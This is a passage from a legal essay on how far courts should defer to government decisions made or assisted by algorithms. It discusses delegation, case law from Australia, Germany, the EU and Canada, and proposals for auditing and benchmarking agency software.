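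Workload is still a reason for deference after automation, but it is a weaker one when someone challenges the program itself. Citron pointed out in earlier work that a thorough check of an agency's software is a large one-time expense that benefits everyone the software affects.

### Power that the legislature gave to somebody else

The delegation objection applies even when someone fully understands the software. A statute usually gives a decision to a named official or body, such as "the Secretary" or "the Commission". A vendor who sets the weights and thresholds in a program makes part of that decision without authority from the legislature.

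Suppose a vendor sets a fraud program to stop payments to anyone who scores above 70, and this cuts off 300 cheats and 200 honest people. A threshold of 85 would cut off 130 cheats and 20 honest people. Somebody has to decide whether stopping 170 more cheats is worth cutting off 180 more honest people. An engineer can calculate those numbers but has no special qualification for choosing between the two thresholds.

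The leading federal case on whether an agency may delegate decisions to outsiders is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). A 1996 statute required the Commission to decide which parts of their networks established local telephone companies had to lease to new competitors, considering whether the competitors would be "impaired" without access. For the switches that served homes and small businesses, the Commission made a provisional national finding of impairment and let state regulators decide where to make exceptions. The states had almost unlimited discretion to define the markets they examined. A company that disagreed could ask the Commission for a ruling, with no assurance of when, or whether, it would answer.

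The court held this unlawful. An agency can normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but it needs affirmative evidence that Congress authorized it to delegate them to outsiders, whether private or public. Judge Stephen Williams explained that "lines of accountability may blur" and that outsiders may pursue their own aims. He also refused to treat the statute's silence as an ambiguity that called for *Chevron* deference, so *Loper Bright* does not weaken the ruling. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, found the earlier case law "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk and credits Williams with putting it in order.

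Under the opinion, an agency may also make its approval conditional on a relevant outside decision, such as a permit from a neighboring town, use outsiders to gather facts, and take their advice. But it may not "rubber-stamp" their recommendations, and vague assurances that it has the last word do not make the arrangement lawful.

A software supplier is only partly comparable to the state regulators. They would have kept making new decisions, market by market, after the Commission had stepped back, whereas a supplier typically delivers a finished program that the agency can test before adopting it and switch off afterward. That arrangement is closer to *Tabor v. Joint Board for Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), which Williams distinguished. In that case a federal board accepted examinations run by private actuarial societies in place of its own, and the court considered this a reasonable shortcut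 because the board supervised the process throughout. A supplier can also argue that its program only gathers facts. That is plausible for software that reads dates from a medical file, but less so for a score that depends on a threshold the supplier chose.

The ban on rubber-stamping is more useful to challengers because it concerns what officials did with the recommendation. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes SweetREX, an AI tool created by an economics undergraduate. The so-called Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations, but could presumably accept them without explanation. If the *Telecom* rule applied to software, a court might well call that a rubber stamp.

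The delegation argument is also in some tension with Calo and Citron's. They distinguish automation from ordinary contracting because human contractors can have real expertise, use discretion and give reasons, whereas they think most government software is built with almost no expertise. The delegation argument assumes that the supplier's staff did exercise judgment, but were the wrong people to do so. Either account may be true of a given system. And an unlawful delegation makes a decision invalid, however good the decision is, so *Telecom* is strictly a reason for striking a decision down. It supports reduced deference only by analogy, where the supplier's role was substantial but lawful.

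### Reasons that a court cannot inspect

Courts may also have no reasoning to review. In *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, Leis (2023) considers formal hearings in which AI finds the facts. A human administrative law judge explains why one doctor's evidence was more convincing than another's, and a court can check that explanation against the record. Leis argues that courts cannot evaluate the "reasoned decisionmaking" of an opaque AI adjudicator in the same way, but sets out to develop a standard of review that would fit within the Administrative Procedure Act.

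Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, writing in The Regulatory Review, connects the opacity of algorithms to the *State Farm* rule, which bars agencies from relying on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. An agency that follows a model using such a factor has used it too, and may never find out. Amazon once built a tool to rank job applicants and found that it penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Salem thinks the risk is greater with language models, because suppliers train them on forums and comment sections full of remarks that no official could lawfully act on, and because commercial licenses often prevent the agency from seeing the training data.

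This argument goes too far in one respect, because a model trained on racist comments has not necessarily used race to decide a particular claim. An agency can test whether it did by submitting the same file a thousand times under different names, which it could hardly do with an official. But the test detects only biases that somebody thought to look for, and Amazon abandoned its tool because it could not be sure that no other bias remained.

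Salem also answers the objection that human minds are opaque too. Courts accept this because they have no alternative, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. Officials also swear an oath, have whistleblower protection that lets them speak candidly, and work under freedom of information laws. This distinction is fair when no person comes between the model and the decision, but weaker otherwise, because the officials who select and test a model are under the same duties as their colleagues. *Machine Rulemaking* expects, much as Coglianese does, that a rule could usually survive arbitrary-and-capricious review if the agency documented the model, but adds that the agency might still fall short of the transparency and rationality that the review is meant to secure.

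### In-house models, slower methods and judges who know less

*Government by Algorithm* (2020), a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, found that federal agencies had developed 53 percent of their AI applications in-house. Purchased systems may be more common now, judging by Brookings' count of contractors, although contractors can also work on projects that an agency leads. The delegation objection does not apply to software that an agency's own staff wrote and understand, and the argument about expertise is much weaker in that case.

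Even an agency that builds its own program may not understand it. Idaho's health and welfare agency made its own tool to set home-care budgets for disabled people and at first refused to explain it, claiming it was a trade secret. When lawyers questioned the staff under oath, each employee said somebody else was responsible until, as one lawyer put it, "everybody was pointing around in a circle". In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that more than 18 percent of the records behind the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The agency had known that up to 15 percent of recipients would get too little money but had never checked how many did.

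A more serious reply is that withholding deference may send agencies back to something worse. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says that AI may make decisions cheaper, better and more consistent, but raises concerns about the displacement of human judgment. Engstrom and Ho worry about expertise, yet they want policy to "spur, not stymie" adoption. If courts were strict with software and lenient with officials, an agency might keep a slow and erratic manual process because it was easier to defend. Calo and Citron themselves blame underfunding for much bad automation, and a court ruling does not give an agency money to hire more nurses. In their Michigan example, officials had expected the new system to eliminate 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

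The *K.W.* case suggests that courts can limit this cost. The judge urged the parties to agree on improvements to the tool, regular testing and a robust appeals process, rather than returning Idaho permanently to manual budgeting. Even so, people would wait longer while an agency did that work, and for someone with no other income the delay could be worse than a moderate risk of error.

Finally, judges usually know less about software than agencies do. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts and legislatures lack the capacity and insight to control agency algorithms from outside, and favors rules that agencies develop internally. But a judge's lack of knowledge justifies deference only if the agency knows more, and in Arkansas it apparently did not. A judge can also notice that witnesses cannot explain a number without being trained in statistics,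 and does not have to design a better model or set anyone's hours.

### Deference for what the agency understood

Given these replies, courts should not automatically withhold deference whenever an agency uses an algorithm. That rule would deny deference to a decision based on a short formula that officials wrote and checked themselves, but allow it for an official's guess. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act. Under *Loper Bright*, the Act requires deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices, so a federal judge cannot drop that standard because the agency seems less expert than it used to be.

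A narrower version of the argument still holds, in which a court defers to the parts of a decision that the agency's own officials understood and chose, but gives no extra weight to an output merely because the agency adopted it. A court can do this under existing tests by finding that an unexplained score is not substantial evidence or that the agency has not reasonably explained its choice. Whether the agency built or bought the software does not by itself determine whether the court defers.

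Few courts have put it this way. The judges in the Idaho case and in a Houston case about teachers' scores relied on due process. The Houston judge said that the scoring system would be rational enough for the Constitution even if it were right only a little more than half the time. A New York trial court came closer in *Lederman v. King* (2016). It found a similar model for scoring teachers arbitrary and capricious, partly because the teacher could not tell what she had to do to get a satisfactory score.

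The narrower version still leaves open how closely courts should look. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have courts look harder where Congress left the agency many value judgments, and where rights or safety are at stake. This partly reverses the usual pattern, since courts tend to defer more when an agency has broad authority. They reason that the more value judgments Congress left to the agency, the more it matters whether the agency or the AI made them. *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, a critical Tech Policy Press article about canceled US humanities grants, accepts that regulators can responsibly use language models for tasks such as finding weaknesses in draft rules.

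Defenders of algorithms agree with part of this argument. In a post on Notice & Comment, Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard. ChatGPT confidently recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He says such an answer would not by itself satisfy arbitrary-and-capricious review.

In Ruth's case, a court would still defer to the agency on the formula in its manual, including the decision that tube feeding is worth 18 hours rather than 15 or 20. It would not defer to the programmer's decision to limit that supplement to people who need help with eating, because no official knew about it. If a contractor's model had produced the 32 hours and nobody at the agency could explain why, the agency would need other evidence of how much care Ruth needs, such as a report from a nurse who had visited her.

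## The case for requiring a human decision before any deference is due

Ruth's official signed a figure that she had not worked out and could not check. On Calo and Citron's argument, that would be a reason for a court to give the figure less weight. On a stricter view, the court should not consider deference at all, because courts defer to decisions, and a decision requires a person who has considered the case and reached a conclusion. A number that nobody considered may be useful evidence of how much care Ruth needs, but the agency has not yet used the power that the legislature gave it.

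The requirement that an official personally consider the evidence is older than computers. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock brokers in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted that assistants could sift and summarize evidence, but insisted that "the one who decides must hear". When the dispute returned in 1941, the Supreme Court established the rule against questioning officials about how they reached a decision. American law therefore requires officials to consider the evidence but makes it hard to find out whether they did.

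### A letter that the tax officer had not read

An Australian court has made the most direct argument for requiring a human decision before any deference is due. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart then discussed the debt with Pintarich, who offered to pay the tax in full. The officer's note shows that he meant to consider the interest later. Pintarich may well have thought that one payment would settle the debt.

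The officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software produced a letter over a Deputy Commissioner's name. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept "a lump sum payment of $839,115.43" by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. That was about $318,000 less than the account showed. The officer did not read the letter before it went out and could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

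In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich relied on a letter from the tax office to argue that it had already used its power to waive the interest on his tax debt and could not use it again. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington thought he had read the letter correctly, but they ruled against him. They held that there is no decision until somebody has reached a conclusion in their own mind and then expressed it outwardly, for example in a letter. The officer who issued Pintarich's letter had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he needed a superior's approval to waive more than $75,000.

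The majority took this test from *Semunigus* (1999), in which a member of a refugee tribunal signed a decision and gave it to the registry staff on the day that further arguments arrived. The dispute was over whether the member could still change his mind, and nobody doubted that he had made it up, so the case is fairly weak authority for what happens when an official has not made up his mind. The majority acknowledged the difference but thought the test described what a decision generally involves. They also accepted that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich, and expected such cases to be rare.

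Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that the test described most decisions, but thought it "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because government departments already relied on software to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside it would understand the result as a decision. A letter from the authorized tax officer about a request the taxpayer had actually made would pass that test, but a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also noted that the bank had lent money in reliance on the letter.

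Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear an appeal because it saw too little chance of success. The majority's test therefore stands.

Requiring a human decision protected the government in *Pintarich*, although supporters of the requirement usually want it as a protection against the government. An agency that regrets a generous letter can call the officer to testify that he never read it, but someone who receives a harsh letter seldom has such a witness. The requirement could also make automated outputs harder to challenge, since Australia's main statute on judicial review applies to "decisions". That risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the majority did not rely on cases about that statute and there are other ways to bring a challenge to court.

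Kerr's test avoids both problems, but it determines only whether there is something to challenge, not whether the output deserves any weight. A court could review anything that looks and operates like a decision but give it no deference until the agency shows that a person considered the case. Ruth could then challenge the 32 hours in court, and the court would not start by favouring that figure.

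### Statutes that supply the missing official

Legislatures have mostly dealt with the problem by attributing the computer's decision to an official. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, which dates from 2001, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorize automation. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it.

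Lawyers were already used to attributing one person's decision to another. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that civil servants can exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, because no minister could deal with every file personally. A deeming statute extends this attribution to software, but in *Carltona* a human official had dealt with the file.

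Australia's current drafting advice, in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), is that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under legislation. The legislation should also nominate, by title, a person who is ultimately responsible, usually the minister or someone senior in the department. Under the note, agencies should take legal advice before they automate anything that calls for judgment, such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. The note does not require the nominated person to look at any individual case.

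A deeming statute establishes that there is a decision, so a claimant has something to appeal against and somebody to hold responsible. It also answers the delegation objection, because the legislature has approved the use of the program. But it doesn't show that anyone applied expertise. Parliament can declare that the Secretary decided how much care a person needs even if neither the Secretary nor anyone else weighed the evidence. A court that defers because of expertise still has to ask whose expertise went into the result.

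### Australia's unfinished reform

Aged care shows how far deeming can go. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) confirms that an algorithm classifies people who need ongoing support at home, which determines their level of funding. A human assessor completes a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the software then produces the classification. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors had no legal power to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. That is worse than Ruth's position, because her official could depart from the formula with written reasons.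 The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were right or establish how many people got a wrong one.

The Senate had already passed a bill in July to restore human oversight. The government voted against it but promised to allow reviews in extenuating circumstances. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* quotes the minister, Sam Rae, telling parliament that "there is no artificial intelligence in our aged care assessment system". Even if that is true, it does not answer the objection to removing human oversight, which applies equally to a short formula.

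The government expects its review route to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants a broader one that would let officials substitute their own decision whenever a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm.

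Reform of the general law has been slower. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme of automated welfare debts, recommended one consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government consulted on this in late 2024. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that submissions asked for clear points at which a person could review or replace an incorrect output. In a survey by the department with only 20 respondents, 85 percent thought it very important that a human could fix a mistake. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports, and consultations continue.

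In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney proposes a single standard for the whole federal government, with human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions. Her bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

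A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to include details of an organization's automated decisions (HSF Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025). The duty covers software that makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect someone. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, adds that under the privacy regulator's guidance, human review of the output does not by itself exempt a decision from this disclosure duty.

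### Where German law lets a computer decide

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when it can choose between lawful outcomes, such as closing a restaurant that breaks hygiene rules or only warning it. It has a margin of assessment when the courts accept its judgment within limits, as they do with the grading of state examinations.

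German judges defer in these two categories. Elsewhere they normally decide for themselves, even when the statute uses a vague term. Section 35a therefore requires a person roughly where courts would defer to the authority and allows full automation where they would not, which brings it closer than any other rule to putting the human-decision view into law.

In Ruth's case, a German court would probably treat "reasonably necessary" as a legal term, despite its vagueness, and apply it afresh. The section might then permit a computer to set her hours, if another law authorized it, but the judge would not have to defer to the computer's figure.

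Section 35a does not cover every automated decision. Germany's tax code has its own rule, which lets a computer issue a tax assessment unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text box on the return. Section 35a also applies only to full automation, so an authority can avoid it by having an official approve what the computer proposes.

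### A score that counts as the decision

The same loophole appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and, most importantly for agencies, for decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. An agency without such a law could argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated because an official signs them.

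The EU Court of Justice made that argument harder to make in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

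The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the party who receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

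*SCHUFA* concerned two private companies, but its reasoning also applies to government. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied that reasoning to software that the public employment service had developed to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. Advisers made the final choice, but the court held that the sorting could still be the decision if it largely determined what they did. By the same reasoning, the 32 hours on Ruth's screen would probably be the decision, even with her official's signature.

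The Court did not say what counts as "strongly", and an official's rate of agreement with the software is an unreliable guide. An official who follows 990 of 1,000 recommendations may be approving them without review, or may be checking carefully and finding that the software is usually right. To tell which, a court would need to know how long each case took, what the official could see, and what happened in the ten cases where the official departed from the recommendation.

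Some European judges have asked for evidence of this kind. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions to cut off drivers the company suspected of fraud. But in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the staff knew or were qualified to judge.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so they would still cover a case like Ruth's. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement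 in it, and ministers may make regulations about what that means.

For most decisions, then, British law has moved human involvement from before the decision to after it. This is cheaper, and it may let officials spend their time on cases where people disagree with the result. But it depends on people noticing that something is wrong and asking for human intervention. If someone appeals without having asked, the tribunal members may be the first people to consider the case.

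### Chinook

Canadian judges have been much more willing than the EU Court to accept a formal human decision. Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to condense applications. Officers can use it to view many applicants' details together and generate standard wording for a refusal. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* classes it as decision support because it does not make or recommend decisions.

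The leading case is *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023). An officer at the Canadian visa post in Ankara refused a man a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when it expired. The applicant argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence, namely Chinook. BC Injury Law reproduces the passage in which Justice Brown agreed that artificial intelligence had assembled the input but found, on the evidence, that a visa officer had made the decision. He reviewed the decision for whether it was fair and reasonable under *Vavilov*. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* quotes his conclusion that focusing instead on whether software was used "would elevate process over substance."

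This is nearly the reverse of *Pintarich*, where the Australian majority treated the officer's thinking as essential. Brown treated it as almost irrelevant once an officer had formally decided. The agency won both cases. Brown's approach has the merit that a badly reasoned refusal fails whether a person or a machine wrote it. Its weakness is that under *Vavilov*, judges must start from the reasons, and reasons taken from a list of standard phrases show very little about whether anyone thought about the applicant.

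Later challenges have mostly failed for lack of evidence. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a woman who suspected that the Chinook software had played a part in her decision because the officer had given her and her relatives largely the same reasons. The Federal Court replied that the family had relied on the same documents, and it dismissed her account of how Chinook worked as speculation. It cited four rulings from 2023, including *Haghshenas* and *Raja v. Canada*, to support its view that using Chinook is not presumptively a problem.

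Better evidence is hard to get. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), Justice Battista considered how much applicants are entitled to know about the use of such tools. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, summarises his answer as "not much at all", and also doubts that Chinook should count as artificial intelligence. An applicant needs proof that the officer did not really consider the case, but has little right to the information that might provide it.

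The Chinook rulings were reasonable on the evidence before the judges. A spreadsheet that displays an application does not decide it, and nobody proved that an officer had pressed a button without reading. But the rulings would be a poor model for software that recommends an outcome. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in its 2024 paper, lists several ways in which a computer can contribute to a decision that a person formally makes. In one of them, the official signs off on the computer's recommendation with little or no analysis. That would count as a human decision under the Canadian approach, but probably not under the approach in *SCHUFA*.

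### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds that none of the main justifications for such a right supports a general one. Those justifications include accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, and treatment as an individual. People make mistakes, discriminate and hide their motives, and a person who demands a human may get a worse decision. Huq thinks a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, would usually be better.

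A statistical model is calibrated when its predictions match what happens. If it gives each of 100 claimants a 20 percent chance of being ineligible, about 20 should turn out to be. An agency could check Ruth's program in a similar way by sending nurses to assess tube-fed people to whom the program gave 32 hours. If the nurses thought these people needed 56 hours on average, the program would be wrong for the whole group, and every one of them would have a claim.

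Ruth's case supports Huq's argument quite well, because a human made the decision and this did not help her. Experiments on human oversight also give reason to doubt that reviewers reliably catch a program's errors.

But calibration is a property of groups. Suppose that 100 tube-fed people need 40 hours of care a week and another 100 need 60, and the program gives all of them 50. The program is perfectly calibrated for tube-fed people as a group, but it gives each of them the wrong number of hours. A better program could separate the two halves if the questionnaire recorded what distinguishes them, but otherwise a person has to ask. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who studies data protection, makes a related argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He distinguishes consistency between cases from "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its own merits, and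 he thinks the latter depends on human judgment.

The dignity-based reply to Huq is that the state treats someone as an object if it settles an important part of her life without anyone attending to her, however accurate the decision. France's 1978 data protection law, an ancestor of Article 22, already barred officials from assessing a person's behavior solely on the basis of an automated profile. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. An official may one day be old, poor or accused of fraud, but a program will not be, however few mistakes it makes.

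Evidence about error rates cannot refute this argument, but it can show how many people would be harmed by acting on it. If officials wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 eligible claimants and a program would wrongly refuse 50, requiring officials to decide means that 30 more people are wrongly refused. Those 30 might reasonably feel that losing the money was a greater indignity than having a program decide their claim. The argument seems strongest where a decision requires judging someone's honesty or character, as in a fraud or asylum case, and weakest where it only requires applying a rate to an income.

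The dignity argument also counts against much human decision-making. An official who signs a claimant's file after a few minutes, without calling her or asking her anything, has not given her much attention. So a court that took the argument seriously could not defer merely because an official's name was on the letter, as the Canadian rulings come close to doing. But it might accept a program's figure as a starting point if a person heard the claimant properly afterward. Ruth's tribunal could have done this by asking her what happens during the hours when nobody is there, and then setting its own figure.

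## The case for deferring only to systems that have been tested and documented

Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision" is useful only if someone checks the calibration and a court can tell that they did. Under Caputo's proposal, "deference to audit", a court would give weight to the technical side of an agency's decision only if the agency had audited its software by testing the system's performance against stated standards and documenting the results. General expertise would not be enough. This resembles *Skidmore* weight, which an agency must also earn through the thoroughness of its work.

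Caputo rejects the more obvious approach of making agencies explain each AI-assisted decision in terms a judge can follow, because he thinks it would encourage plausible stories that have little to do with how the software produced its result. He also thinks judges are better at checking procedures than mathematics. He writes that a court could not tell whether a model of how pollutants disperse in air uses the right parameters, but could tell whether the agency had validated the model and kept checking it. This underrates judges a little, since the court in *Chemical Manufacturers* saw that a dispersion model for gases was no use for a solid.

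### The Model and System Dossier

An agency that adopted an AI system to make rules or decide cases would have to compile a "Model and System Dossier" and add it to the administrative record. Caputo suggests that the dossier have nine parts.

| Part | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | What the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether officials use their discretion in practice |
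| Data | Where the training data came from and what gaps it has |
| Performance | Error rates and other measures, with separate figures for different groups and types of case |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the system fail, the weaknesses they exposed, and the reasons for going ahead despite any that remain |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice if accuracy slips, and what it will do then |
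| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about an individual decision, and how reliable that is |
| Change log | Each retraining or other alteration, with the reason for it |
| Responsibility | Which officials own the system and can authorize changes |
| Supplier | The agency's rights to audit the product and obtain data, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

The amount of documentation needed would depend on the stakes. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits needs far more than one that sorts the mail.

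In Ruth's case, the tribunal would have known which official to ask about the missing 18 hours. But a Dossier records only the tests that someone thought to run. A contractor who tested the program by age, sex and region could have produced a respectable Dossier without finding the mistake.

### When an update needs new procedure

Software often changes after an agency has approved it. Caputo would require a new procedure only when a change is "material", to avoid repeating the process for every small adjustment. To decide whether a change is material, the agency would consider its effect on the approval rate, the factors that drive the results, particular groups, and the basic design of the model.

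Suppose Ruth's program serves 10,000 people, of whom 200 are tube-fed. An update cuts 24 hours a week from each tube-fed person, or 4,800 hours in total, and divides them among the other 9,800 people, who gain about half an hour each. The average stays the same, so an agency that monitored only the average would miss the change. The change is clearly material under Caputo's test because of its effect on one group.

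The agency would then have to update the Dossier, give notice and explain the effect it expects. Caputo describes this as lighter than notice and comment, the usual public consultation on a new rule. One obstacle is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), where the Supreme Court held that courts cannot require notice and comment for a change in an agency's interpretation if the Administrative Procedure Act does not. Caputo replies that an update that changes the standard people have to meet amends the rule, so the Act's procedure for amendments applies. But for a binding rule, that procedure is normally full notice and comment, not the lighter version he proposes. Congress could solve the problem by enacting the lighter version.

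### Earning the presumption and losing it

To earn deference, an agency would compile the Dossier, run the tests, monitor the system, log the changes and get independent confirmation that it had met the auditing standards. A court would then presume that the "technical components" of its action were reasonable. An agency that had not done this would face more skeptical review. Caputo hopes that agencies would therefore shift money from defensive paperwork to testing.

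A challenger could rebut the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, a known weakness the agency had not addressed, or inadequate monitoring. A general claim that algorithms are untrustworthy would not be enough. The Chemical Manufacturers Association would still have won under this rule, because it could name the false assumption in the model. Ruth might win too, if her lawyer noticed that nobody had tested the program on a person with a feeding tube.

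Judges can check that a Dossier exists but not that it is true, so the scheme depends on auditors. Caputo wants agencies to have their own audit units. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the inspectors general, who investigate individual agencies, would provide a check from outside those units. A central office, perhaps in the Office of Management and Budget, would focus on the systems that most affect people's lives, such as those used in immigration and benefits.

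If an agency failed to meet the standards, a court could set its decisions aside, or send the matter back and leave the decisions in force meanwhile. Caputo generally prefers to leave them in force in very large programs, because setting them all aside could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many the flaw did not affect. He accepts that a court may have to set decisions aside if a system has systematically refused eligible people. Courts could also order an agency to fix a particular failing, bring in outside auditors, change how it buys software, or disclose a supplier's secrets in confidence.

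### The 6,000

Suppose 200,000 eligible people claim a benefit and the system wrongly refuses 3 percent of them, or 6,000 people. The audit standard allows 5 percent, so the system would pass even if it wrongly refused 10,000. It therefore passes an honest audit, and the agency receives its presumption.

If the presumption covers only the agency's choice of the system, it does little harm to the 6,000. A judge would not strike down the system over a 3 percent error rate, which seems right, particularly if officials used to do worse. Each of the 6,000 could still argue that the system got their own case wrong. But if the presumption also covers each individual result, a claimant would have to find a flaw in the system, and there might be none apart from the error rate that the auditors had already accepted. Caputo's phrase "technical components" leaves it unclear which he means.

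Extending the presumption to individual results would be a mistake, because the people who appeal are not typical of the people refused. Suppose another 100,000 people claim the benefit without being eligible, and the system correctly refuses 95,000 of them. It has now refused 101,000 people, 6,000 of them wrongly. People who qualify are probably more likely to appeal. If half of those wrongly refused appeal and one in twenty of the others do, the tribunal receives 3,000 good appeals and 4,750 bad ones. The system was then wrong in nearly 39 percent of the cases the tribunal hears, compared with about 6 percent of all refusals.

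The other 3,000 eligible people never appeal, so the tribunal cannot help them. If many of them share a rare condition, the agency's monitoring might reveal the pattern, but they would still need the agency to reopen their cases. A court that only told the agency to improve its Dossier would leave them without the money.

### Keeping some cases for officials

Engstrom and Ho propose a simpler test, which they call "prospective benchmarking". When an agency introduces an AI tool, it would set aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide in the conventional way, and then compare the results. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off Insight, its tool for finding errors in draft disability decisions, in a random set of cases. The agency had tested a different tool by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused, so any improvement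 could have come from more committed managers in the branches that volunteered.

Random selection can find errors that nobody thought to look for. If Ruth's agency had sent nurses to assess 1,000 randomly chosen clients out of its 10,000, about 20 would have been tube-fed. The nurses would have given these people far more hours than the program did, and the agency would have noticed the gap. The nurses would also have kept their skills.

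Engstrom and Ho acknowledge some weaknesses in benchmarking. Officials who have got used to a tool may look only for the problems it flags, so their agreement with it proves less than it seems to. Officials who fear for their jobs may work harder than usual on the benchmark cases to make the software look bad. Engstrom and Ho suggest using teams and including people who did the job before the software arrived. A more basic limitation is that a model trained on officials' past decisions may share their mistakes, which the benchmark would not show.

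Congress could require benchmarking, or tell courts to defer more to agencies that do it. Engstrom and Ho think courts could also hold that using a tool without benchmarking it is arbitrary and capricious. They don't expect many agencies to benchmark voluntarily, because an agency has more to gain from announcing that a tool works than from finding out that it doesn't.

A claimant cannot learn from an audit or a benchmark what happened in her own case. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) address this problem better in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, although they write about records rather than deference. They start from the way English judges review decisions, which includes checking what information the official considered. They want organizations to keep records when they commission a system, build the model, use it to make decisions, and investigate it afterward.

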